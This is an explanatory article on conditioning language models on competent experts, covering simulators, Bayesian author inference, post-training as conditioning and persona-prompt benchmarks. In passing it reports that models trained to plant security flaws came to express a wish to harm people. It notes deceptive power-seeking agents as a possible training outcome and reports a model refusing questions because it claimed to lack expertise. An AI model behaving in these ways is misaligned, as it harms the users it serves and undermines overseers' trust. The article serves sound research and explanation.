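# Conditioning predictive models on competent experts to obtain expert-level plans

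## What it means to ask a predictive model for an expert's work

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. Conditioning such a model on a competent expert means giving it the opening of a document that a skilled engineer, scientist or mathematician would probably have written, and using the model's continuation as the work. The idea comes from AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The people who proposed it wanted designs, research plans and proofs from a system that only predicts text and has no aims of its own.

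### How a language model produces a document

Models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous collection of books, news articles, computer code and web discussions. At each point in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability in similar places.

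The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities are accurate. If seven writers in ten continue a certain sentence with "steel" and three with "timber", the model does best by giving "steel" 0.7 and "timber" 0.3, and a more confident guess would raise its average penalty.

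Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It produces a base model, which is a predictive model, or predictor, meaning that it estimates what text comes next in some body of data.

To get a document from it, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds that token to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This is sampling. The text that the user supplies at the start is the prompt. For a continuation made of the tokens c₁, c₂, …, cₘ, the probability of the whole is a product of single steps:

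p(continuation | prompt) = p(c₁ | prompt) × p(c₂ | prompt, c₁) × … × p(cₘ | prompt, c₁, …, cₘ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Conditioning means fixing some text or other observation and sampling what the model predicts alongside it. Prompting is the most common way to do this. The prompt appears in every factor on the right, so changing it can shift the probability of every later word.

Prediction of this sort can be difficult. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of the question "What is 347 × 28?" followed by the start of a worked solution. To continue it accurately, a model needs some way of doing long multiplication. Predicting people is harder. The continuation of a story or a forum thread depends on what each participant believes and wants, so a good predictor has to represent that too.

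Commercial chatbots have also gone through post-training, which follows pretraining. Developers show the model chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. For a chatbot, the material is mostly dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. A prompt alone can achieve some of the same effect. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 Askell and colleagues turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. This conditioned the predictor on a helpful character, much as one might condition it on an expert.

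The distinction between base and post-trained models matters more now than it did then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining. An argument about base models therefore needs a separate check before anyone applies it to commercial systems.

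### The proposal, and a footbridge

The proposal is to write the opening of a document that only a competent expert would continue, let the model continue it, and read off the rest. Suppose a town needs a footbridge with a span of 40 metres, and someone gives a predictor this opening:

> Design report for a 40-metre footbridge. Prepared by the senior structural engineer. Independently checked and approved for construction. Section 1: site data and loads.

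The person writing the prompt would have to add the facts of the site, since training text doesn't reveal how firm the ground is on one particular river bank. The model then writes the report, which eventually requires a calculation. Suppose the deck is 3 metres wide and spans 40 metres, and the engineer allows for a crowd weighing 5 kilonewtons per square metre, about half a tonne. Each metre of span then carries 15 kilonewtons. For a beam resting on a support at each end, the largest bending moment, which determines how strong the beam must be, is the load per metre times the square of the span, divided by eight. The crowd alone therefore produces a bending moment of 15 × 40² ÷ 8, or 3,000 kilonewton-metres.

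A competent engineer would write 3,000 at that point in the report, so an accurate prediction of what the engineer writes is also the right answer. The proposal depends on this match, which holds wherever competent engineers get things right.

A plain request is often a poor prompt for a predictive model, because the text that follows a request in a document may not be an answer. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model from the AI company Anthropic, the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model produced the closing lines of a programming notebook file instead of a poem. Such a file is one kind of document where that line might appear.

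To be expert-level, the footbridge report must be correct, complete and usable by a builder, as well as professional in tone. Its calculations must follow from the loads, and a bridge built to its drawings must stand up and not sway alarmingly when people walk on it. The report must cover even the dull parts, such as foundations, bearings, connections, drainage and handrails. It must also give dimensions, steel grades, bolt sizes and an order of assembly definite enough for a builder to price the job and start work.

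The prompt above also includes the false claim that someone has checked the design. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of condition an observation conditional. It fixes what the data shows, here a page that claims approval, but it cannot directly fix the fact that the bridge is sound. Any assurance about the design has to come from someone checking it afterwards.

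### Where the idea came from

In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay *Simulators*, based on work done while at the company Conjecture. Earlier theorists had sorted possible AIs into agents, which pursue a goal; oracles, which answer questions truthfully; and genies, which carry out commands. janus argued that GPT, the essay's name for any model of the current standard design trained on next-token prediction, fits none of these categories. Training rewards it for realism, which includes faithfully predicting people when they are wrong. janus proposed the word "simulator" and compared the model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to things that move according to those laws. On this view, one model can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill up to the limit of its own power. A foolish answer may therefore show only that the prompt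 called for a foolish author, just as a failed exam shows a student's limits and not a flaw in the laws of physics.

Hubinger and colleagues turned this picture into a plan in January 2023. They proposed having the model predict the most useful outputs that humans might produce, and avoiding having it predict other AI systems. In the abstract, they call such conditioning the "safest known way" to draw human-level and slightly superhuman abilities out of large language models and similar future systems. They base this comparative judgement on argument rather than measurement. They reason that prediction is a simple objective, so training is more likely to produce a model that only predicts. They also warn in the abstract of "potentially fatal safety problems", especially when a model predicts the output of an AI without the model's users knowing.

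Predictive models appealed because they seemed to offer expert work without an AI that has aims of its own. Theorists had long argued that a capable agent with almost any goal has reason to gather resources, keep itself running and prevent changes to that goal, which would put it in conflict with the people in charge of it. The work most in demand was alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a forerunner of the 2023 paper, suggests simulating a superhuman alignment researcher to speed up that research, or even finish it. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* has the same goal and treats the method as a way to trade one danger against others, including the danger of running out of time.

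Hubinger and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They gave a post-trained GPT-3.5 model the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and set it to always choose the most likely next token. The model generated text saying that no single solution exists. They then presented the prompt as a technical report from ARC, a research group in the field, and added an "Introduction" heading. This time the model generated text claiming to present a full solution and a comprehensive approach. The passage they print contains no solution, and they say they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt. The new prompt clearly changed the kind of document the model produced, but it is much less clear whether it improved the quality of the thinking.

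They used alignment research as an example, but expected the same techniques and problems in any other task of equal difficulty. A bridge design has the advantage that an outsider can say what would count as success.

### What "without being agentic" claims

An agent is a system that chooses its outputs for their effects on the world, in pursuit of a goal. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, reports that no definition is widely accepted, and loosely characterises such systems by properties that include goal-directedness and long-term planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a more precise criterion: a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program meets this criterion because it prefers winning to losing, but a model that has learned only the distribution of human text does not.

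A coin-flip experiment shows how a post-trained model can differ from a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in a user's voice that offered two tasks and said a coin flip would decide between them. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. Post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants of the experiment, its base model typically gave each result about half the time. The post-trained result is odd because, as *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) explains, standard post-training scores only the Assistant's words and gives no direct signal about what users write. Favoring one side of a coin flip is far removed from producing a plan, but a pure predictor would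 not show this preference.

A predictor delivers expert work without being agentic if it computes a likely text and does not choose that text for its effects. If the footbridge report recommends a steel truss, that is because an engineer in that position would probably have recommended one. Whether the town then builds the bridge plays no part in the computation.

The main reason to expect this of a base model is how developers train it. Janus points out in *Simulators* that during pretraining, nobody evaluates the consequences of text the model produces. Training doesn't reward it for making later text easier to predict or for avoiding being switched off. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the model with a person who has to predict the contents of a manuscript held at Oxford. The person might telephone the librarian, but GPT does not, even if it could explain how to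 make the call.

The claim applies to the model, not to the characters in its text. The engineer in the report is a simulated agent who wants the bridge to stand and may argue, plan and persuade to that end. People can also build an agent around a predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes doing this by putting a goal into the prompt at every step and acting on the model's sample of what a human with that goal would have written. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) accepts this separation between predicting and acting, and would keep all agency with humans or in outside code that people can audit. This is close to the older hope for "tool AI", software that works out answers and leaves the acting to others. But once developers train the predictor itself on feedback from the results of its outputs, they bring back the pressure to choose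 outputs for their consequences.

Training a language model on prediction does not guarantee that it becomes a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list other things it might become, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent seeking power. They write that if all one knows about a model is that its developers trained it on prediction, there is nothing one can safely do with it, because its behaviour in unfamiliar situations could be anything. The case for the proposal therefore holds only if the model is a predictor.

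Even granting that, the footbridge example leaves three questions open. The first is whether an opening that fits a senior engineer's work produces a better design than a plain request. The second is whether a model that predicts a planner takes on the planner's agency, since a sound design requires planning. The third is what the model predicts when the request goes beyond the max-human level, where no human is a likely author. That level is what a group of highly capable people could achieve under ideal conditions in a reasonable time.

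## How a prompt selects the author being imitated

The opening of a document is evidence about who wrote it. If a bending moment on the page is correct, the writer probably designs beams, and their next paragraph will differ from a hobbyist's. A model has to use such evidence to predict text well, even though training text seldom labels its writers by skill. The latent author is the unobserved writer, including their skill and aims. An expert conditional is a prompt, or some other condition, meant to make a competent human expert the most likely latent author.

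### Weighing the possible authors

For an opening c and a continuation y, the rules of probability give:

p(y | c) = Σₐ p(a | c) × p(y | a, c)

The sum runs over every possible author a. p(a | c) is the probability that author a wrote the opening, and p(y | a, c) is the probability that this author would continue with y. The prediction is an average over authors, weighted by how likely each is to have written the opening. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the same formula for dialogue and argue that a base model approaches it, given enough representative training text. The model need not carry out the sum step by step. Training penalises inaccurate probabilities, and the formula gives the accurate ones.

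The weights follow from Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. Each author's weight is their prior probability multiplied by the chance that they would have written the text so far, rescaled so that all the weights add up to one.

The footbridge report can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. Judging by the opening alone, there is a 5% chance that the writer is an expert, an 80% chance that the writer is an amateur and a 15% chance that the writer is a fiction writer. The report then gives a correct load calculation.

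| Author | Prior | Chance of writing the calculation | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5% | 0.5 | 0.0250 | 58.8% |
| Amateur | 80% | 0.02 | 0.0160 | 37.6% |
| Fiction writer | 15% | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 3.5% |

One correct calculation raises the probability that the author is an expert from 5% to about 59%, because an expert is 25 times as likely as an amateur to write it. The probability that a second, equally difficult calculation will be correct therefore rises from about 4% to about 30%, although the model's knowledge of beams has not changed. If the second calculation is also correct, the probability that the author is an expert rises to 97%, assuming each author's successes are independent.

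Evidence of carelessness shifts the probabilities just as fast. Suppose that after the first correct calculation, the page contains a slip that an expert makes 1% of the time and the other two make 20% of the time. The probability that the author is the expert falls back to about 7%.

Each token the model samples is added to the opening and becomes further evidence about the author. In the ideal case, sampling from the mixture is equivalent to drawing an author at random and then letting that author write. If the expert has a probability of 59%, about 41 in 100 reports would still come from an amateur or a fiction writer, so a user who samples a single poor report learns little about the best report the model could produce.

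A job title also leaves most of the author's traits unspecified. Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits describes a whole population, so two runs from the same description may give the speaker additional traits that contradict each other. They recommend adding any new trait to the text before continuing, or starting from a long life story or a sample of one person's own dialogue. By the same reasoning, a few pages of an engineer's real calculations should narrow down the possible authors more than the words "senior structural engineer".

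The model has to infer the author's circumstances as well as the author. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a strong model could get by with simulating one writer at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings. A design report, for example, depends on the client, the ground and the building code. The model also has to infer how the report got into the training data, and they compare that whole collection process to a camera pointed at the world.

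What a model infers from a condition depends on what else it has learned. For example, a model might be told that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has learned little about him, it might infer that he wanted to return to his family. If it has learned that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer an earthquake. The person writing a prompt chooses the words but has much less control over which explanation for them the model infers.

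### When a page only claims expertise

An observation conditional fixes what appears on the page, and anyone can type a job title. Suppose the heading "Prepared by the senior structural engineer" would appear on 40% of the experts' documents, 2% of the amateurs' and 40% of the fiction writers'. Starting from the same priors, the heading rules out most of the amateurs and raises the probability that the author is an expert from 5% to 21%. It also raises the probability of a fiction writer from 15% to over 62%, because a novelist writing about an engineer would use the same heading. If the correct load calculation then follows, it rules out most of the fiction writers, and the probability of an expert rises to 92%.

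The two GPT-3.5 samples that Hubinger and colleagues printed are consistent with this account. The model produced text that claimed a full solution to the alignment problem only when they marked the prompt as an ARC technical report. A document with only the bare title is more likely to discuss the problem than to solve it. Each sample was their first attempt. At the same setting, a purely pretrained GPT-3 model mostly repeated itself or recited memorised text, though it too seemed to treat the bare title as something other than a solution. Hubinger and colleagues had also included an example with a future date in the prompt, but withdrew it when further checks left them unsure that the effect was real. The samples are instructive as history, but they are weak evidence because there are only two, from a model that is now several generations old.

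A model may also treat a prompt as parody, just as it may treat one as fiction. Hubinger and colleagues note that the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' post as well as a serious one. They suggest adding observations that would be unlikely if the post were a joke: it is still online on several days other than April 1, other sources analyse its details, and named researchers sign statements with cryptographic keys. For a footbridge, the equivalents might be a checker's comments on particular bolts, a contractor's queries and an inspection record from five years later.

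The details added to a prompt have to agree with one another. A video with subtle violations of physics could lead a model to predict an animated film. Similarly, a report whose foundation design doesn't suit its soil data could lead the model to continue it as a classroom exercise.

Dates and web addresses can also help specify the source. Developers could attach both to every training document, and a user could then ask for a page from a particular reputable site. Hubinger and colleagues suggest inserting these tags at random points in the text. A user could then also open a tag in the middle of a document and see which address the model predicts, which directly checks the source the prompt has selected. The tags are still only evidence of the source, and a model trained on mislabelled documents will give them less weight. Developers would therefore have to keep the tags accurate throughout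 training, but false tags in a prompt would do no harm if the model has learned to predict only its training data.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, similarly proposes selecting for skill by labeling the training code according to its quality, then conditioning on the "high quality" label when using the model.

Future dates work less well than past ones. A user might date a report 2050 to get the model to imitate more advanced engineers, but a model trained only on past text may assign a higher probability to someone today having made up the date. Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. The results were inconsistent, since the model could reject an article dated 2050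 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. They concluded only tentatively that the model treated text about the future as fiction. Training on documents in chronological order, so that the model always predicts text later than what it has seen, might make such prompts work better.

A prompt can also fail by being too strange. If few real events could have produced the text, the most likely explanation may be that someone wrote it as a prompt. Training data contain many prompts, and the accurate continuation would then be more of the prompt. After "Section 1: site data and loads", the model might list further requirements for the report and stop without writing it.

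Marks and colleagues describe a similar confusion in Claude Opus 4.5. They sent it only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder. The model replied with the rest of a computer program, of the kind that sends requests to a language model.

Hubinger and colleagues consider disguising the prompt by screening it with a second model or adding authentic-looking metadata. They doubt that this can work, because some things are easier to check than to fake. For example, nobody can find the factors of certain very large numbers, but anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Alternatively, the model could learn to continue a prompt as though it were a real page, even when it is plainly a prompt. They think it quite plausible, though uncertain, that training will produce this behaviour. They add that developers have a commercial reason to encourage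 it, since customers have no use for a model that only lengthens prompts. If the model recognises a page as machine-made, it may also infer that the author is an AI.

### Signs that models estimate skill

Chess allows a direct test of whether a predictor estimates an author's skill, because chess players have numerical ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters, and the models learned to predict the next character without being given the rules or the players' ratings.

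Karvonen then tested whether players' ratings could be read from the trained network's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text. He trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to use the activations to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model. The same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time on a network with random, untrained weights, so the moves themselves contain a good deal of information about rating, and training added only about 21 percentage points.

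A probe can find information that the network never uses, so changing the model's estimate of the player's skill is a stronger test. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the resulting "skill vector" to the model's activations during play. This changed only the model's internal estimate of skill, not its past moves. The model played against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, rated roughly 1300. The figures below are the larger model's percentage win rates over 5,000 games, counting a draw as half a win.

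| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

Twenty random moves look like a game between two very bad players, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. If the model then predicts bad players' moves, that would explain much of the drop from 69.6% to 16.7%. Adding the skill vector reversed about half of the drop. The rest may be due to the odd positions, which resemble few in the training games.

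In games from the normal start, adding skill gained less than three points. Karvonen suggests that the average player in the training data, rated about 1690, was already stronger than the model, which left little room for improvement. The intervention recovered ability that a misleading opening had suppressed but added very little new ability. Selecting a better author for the footbridge report should have the same limit, because p(y | a, c) is only the model's estimate of what an expert would write.

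*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* found a similar effect when it tested Codex on 158 programming problems. Each prompt first showed three other problems with solutions that were either correct or subtly buggy. The bugs were slips such as counting one item too many, so the code usually ran but gave a wrong answer. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

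Author inference explains this easily, because three buggy solutions suggest a careless programmer. Another possibility is that unusual input makes the model perform worse. The Codex paper considers this unlikely to be a large factor, because the public code Codex was trained on is full of such mistakes. The widening gap also favours author inference, since larger models should be better at both handling unusual input and picking up clues about the writer.

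A later experiment weakens the case somewhat. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave models half-written programs to finish. On one set of problems, they solved between 41.1% and 54.9% at the first attempt when the code was clean, and between 0.5% and 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. They did better with no starting code than with the buggy code. In 90% of the failures, though, the models' usual completions were the same as for the clean code, so they had not reacted to the bug and can't have been inferring a careless author from it. The task was also harder than the Codex one, because a correct ending had to work around a fault already in the program. The Codex examples are a cleaner test of author inference because they didn't change the new problem.

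In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a vector in chat models that closely resembles Karvonen's skill vector. It is the difference between activations on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and activations on sentences from self-described beginners. Adding it to the activations made the models' answers to professional questions more complex, and subtracting it made them simpler. In a hiring task, the smallest of the three models they tested recommended 49.6% of candidates without the vector, 74.6% with it added, and 24.8% with it subtracted.

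Their vector tracks the skill of the user, or of a job candidate, and gives no direct evidence about the author the model is imitating. It does show that estimates of competence affect the output of models far more general than a chess-playing model. The estimate also shifted when users mentioned a high or low income, which is irrelevant to skill, so a passing remark in an expert prompt may alter more than its writer intends.

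### Post-training as conditioning

Training can also change the weights on the authors. In reinforcement learning, developers assign each text x a reward r(x) and adjust the model to raise its average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, if reward is the only objective, the best possible model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. In practice, researchers have found that training for reward alone makes text less fluent and more repetitive in translation, summarisation, storytelling and other tasks.

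The common remedy is a penalty for leaving the base model. If p is the base model's distribution over texts and q is the new one, training maximises:

average of r(x) under q − β × D(q, p)

Here D(q, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is the average under q of log(q(x) ÷ p(x)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving away. The best possible q is then:

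q*(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) ÷ Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective can be rewritten in terms of q* as β log Z − β × D(q, q*). The first term is fixed, so the objective is greatest when the divergence between q and q* is zero, which happens when q equals q*.

The result has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) in place of the likelihood. Suppose a base model writes experts' reports 5% of the time, and graders give those reports a reward of 1 and all others 0. The best model then writes experts' reports 28% of the time when β is 0.5 and 74% of the time when β is 0.25. As β approaches zero, the share approaches 100%.

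Reward of this kind reweights texts that the base model could already write. If the base model gives a text zero probability, no finite reward can raise it. The reward also depends on what the graders prefer, so if they can't tell an expert's report from a confident bluff, both get the same reward. Korbak and colleagues warn that a learned reward only approximates what people want, and that training can exploit its errors.

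Simple filtering has the same effect and needs no training. A program can draw drafts from the base model and keep only those that pass a check. In the footbridge example, about one draft in 24 would contain the correct load calculation, and 59% of those would be the expert's, the same share as when the prompt contained the calculation.

All this describes the ideal endpoint of training, which a real run only approximates. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. It does not yet explain a regular relation other researchers found between reward and distance from the base model, and it is little help in choosing settings such as β.

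### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues extend the idea to commercial assistants. According to their persona selection model, published in February 2026, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the terms used above, the Assistant is the latent author of every reply. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

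This helps explain some odd results. Researchers trained models to put security flaws into code, and the models began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who secretly plants flaws is more likely to be malicious than an average programmer, so the training made the models more likely to imitate malicious characters. When researchers kept essentially the same examples but changed the requests to ask openly for insecure code, the broad change disappeared, since writing insecure code on request isn't evidence of malice. In another case, training on old-fashioned names for birds led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. Flawed work in the training data changes which author the model imitates, as the buggy examples in the Codex prompts did.

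Marks and colleagues also cite one group's finding that a direction in the networks' activations tracks how Assistant-like a character is. The Assistant is at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. The same direction already exists in the base models.

The persona selection model comes from Anthropic, which sells such an assistant, so independent tests matter. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for traits in copies of the open model OLMo-3 saved at 17 points in its pretraining. They extracted directions for traits such as malice and flattery after 0.22% of pretraining, and these early directions still changed the finished assistant's behaviour. The results broadly held for a second model. This fits the claim that post-training draws on characters already present.

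None of the four traits studied was a technical skill, however. Humour, which takes more linguistic competence than rudeness or malice, had barely appeared by the end of pretraining, so expertise may also be slow to form.

If post-training fixes one author, a prompt has less influence over which author the model imitates. Kang and colleagues argue that an assistant's personality becomes largely independent of the text it is given. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own output, while the post-trained versions predicted their own output very well and human replies much less well. An instruction to write as a structural engineer therefore affects a chatbot differently from how it affects a base model, and the chatbot may produce the Assistant's version of an engineer.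 Benchmark tests are needed to determine whether that improves or worsens the design.

Marks and colleagues find the strict view that post-training is nothing more than conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence. The coin-flip result counts against it. So does a test in which they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list for making anthrax, outside any dialogue. A pure predictor would continue the list, but the model changed the subject every time. Post-trained models also contain some internal features that their base models lack, under 1% of the total in one study. One group found that models struggle to learn new forms of encryption during post-training, but another found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities their base models never had.

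They also separate the choice of a character from the skill with which the model portrays it. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. They suspect that the underlying model is failing when assistants claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, since a knowledgeable Assistant would get it right. A wrong bending moment in the footbridge report could have either cause. The prompt may have selected a careless engineer, in which case better evidence in the opening could fix the error, or the model may be unable to do the calculation whichever author it imitates.

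Heavier post-training could make persona selection a poorer guide to a model's behaviour, because it gives the model more chance to learn things that no character in the pretraining data could do. Marks and colleagues expect this to happen to some extent. Their intuition, though, is that the persona selection model predicted assistants' behaviour as well after 2025 as before it, even though developers scaled up post-training substantially that year.

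## Whether asking for an expert improves the answers

The simplest way to condition a model on an expert is a persona prompt, a sentence before the task that says who the model is supposed to be, such as "You are a world-class expert in physics". Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all recommend prompts like this to their customers. Researchers can test the sentence's effect by comparing a model's scores on the same exam questions with and without it. Nearly all such tests have used post-trained chat models, so their results show how the sentence affects the Assistant and are weaker evidence about a pure predictor.

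### Exam questions with a job title attached

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from OpenAI and two from Google on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the relevant field get 65% of them right, and skilled outsiders with unrestricted web access get 34%. The second set was 300 questions from MMLU-Pro on engineering, law and chemistry, each with ten options. Each model answered each question 25 times under every prompt. The prompts named experts in various fields, or described a layperson, a young child, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

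On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably beat the plain prompt for any model. On MMLU-Pro, none did for five of the six models, and Basil and colleagues counted nine statistically significant drops in performance. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained about nine percentage points with the engineering expert, and the other four experts also helped. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gain, so the team suspects the improvement was a quirk of one model.

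Matching the expert to the subject made no general difference either. But when the prompt named an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in about 42% of attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on weaker models. They gave nine open models, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, 27 tasks in factual knowledge, logic and mathematics. Some expert labels stayed the same for a whole task. A separate model wrote the others to fit each question, at three levels of detail, such as "history", "ancient history" and "Minoan civilization".

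Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert label. In many of those tasks, they made no difference. In the best case, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. Gemma-2-27B, given the narrowest labels, got worse on 22% of tasks, twice the share on which it improved. Physics and engineering were among the subjects where expert labels did not help.

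Averaged over all models and tasks, only the two narrower kinds of question-specific label gave a significant gain. Each step towards a narrower specialism added about 0.8 points. This small effect may not come from expertise, because a label such as "expert in properties of the ceiling function" is a hint that the question depends on the ceiling function.

The same study found much larger effects from irrelevant details. When models were told that their name was Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favourite colour was green, the score fell by almost 30 percentage points in some cases. That figure overstates the typical harm because it reflects the worst of twelve names or six colours. But names and colours also lowered scores on average, and larger models were no more resistant. An ideal predictor should hardly change its answers, since a first name is almost no evidence of skill in algebra.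 Instructing the model to ignore irrelevant traits helped only the models with 70 billion weights or more.

A third group, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Overall accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the persona may push the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, but they did not test this directly.

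They also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests on which another language model grades the answers out of ten. Here the results went both ways:

| Type of request | Change with a matching expert persona |
|---|---|
| Extracting information | +0.65 |
| Science and engineering | +0.60 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 |
| Mathematics | −0.10 |
| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

The gain in science and engineering is little reason to expect a better bridge design, because Hu and colleagues attribute it to a more structured layout, which the grading model scored higher, and not to any added knowledge. Similarly, when asked to draft an email to a supervisor, the model with a writing persona added a subject line and a list of specific points, and its grade rose from 7 to 9. On a question about the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, a mathematician persona turned a correct answer into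 a wrong one.

### Why the label adds so little

One explanation follows from the author-mixture formula. If post-training has already made a competent author very likely, a claim of competence has little left to add. Invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose competent authors answer 80% of questions correctly and careless ones 30%. For a base model, an ordinary exam page has a 10% chance of a competent author; for a post-trained model, the chance is 95%. An expert label is four times as likely to come from a competent author as from a careless one, and a novice label is four times less likely. The expected scores, in percent, are then:

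| Model | Novice label | No label | Expert label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 31.4 | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| Post-trained | 71.3 | 77.5 | 79.4 |

The expert label raises the base model's score by ten points and the post-trained model's by only two. In the post-trained model, the novice label lowers the score by three times as much as the expert label raises it, although the two labels are equally strong evidence. Basil and colleagues found roughly the same asymmetry. Expert personas mostly had no effect, but several low-knowledge personas lowered scores. On GPQA Diamond, the layperson, child and toddler prompts all lowered o4-mini's score, and the toddler prompt lowered GPT-4o's. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and layperson prompts lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score. Their baseline already included a claim of competence, because the test's standard instructions called the model "a very intelligent assistant".

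Author inference predicts the lower scores from low-knowledge personas, since people who admit to having no training in a subject get more answers wrong. The drop also shows that the models can respond to information about skill, so the lack of gain from expert labels is not simply due to the models failing to notice them.

Another explanation for the drop is that developers train chat models to play the roles users give them, so a model told to be a toddler may get things wrong because it is following that instruction. Exam scores can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. Neither explains why the young-child prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on GPQA Diamond by about ten points, since a real child wouldn't know graduate chemistry. Basil and colleagues also treat that result as an oddity of the model, which is reasonable given the dozens of comparisons they made.

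Information about the person asking can matter as well. *Who's Asking?* (2025) gave six models a description of the questioner instead of the answerer. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, a questioner whose background did not fit the subject could lower a model's accuracy by up to 55% relative to its usual level. A questioner from the right field raised accuracy for almost all the models. This fits author inference if the model infers the answerer from the whole page, including the question, because a colleague probably answers when a biomedical researcher asks. It would also fit a simpler account in which irrelevant text distracts the model.

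Models still respond to personas after post-training. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions, using short descriptions of a person followed by a choice between two answers. The average effect of a persona after post-training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the corresponding base model. In one model, OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of trait and task, but weakened the effect of gender. The questions concerned opinions, decisions and social judgements, which have no correct answers, so the results don't show whether expertise behaves the same way. They do suggest that the expert label fails because there is little room to improve, rather than because it has no influence.

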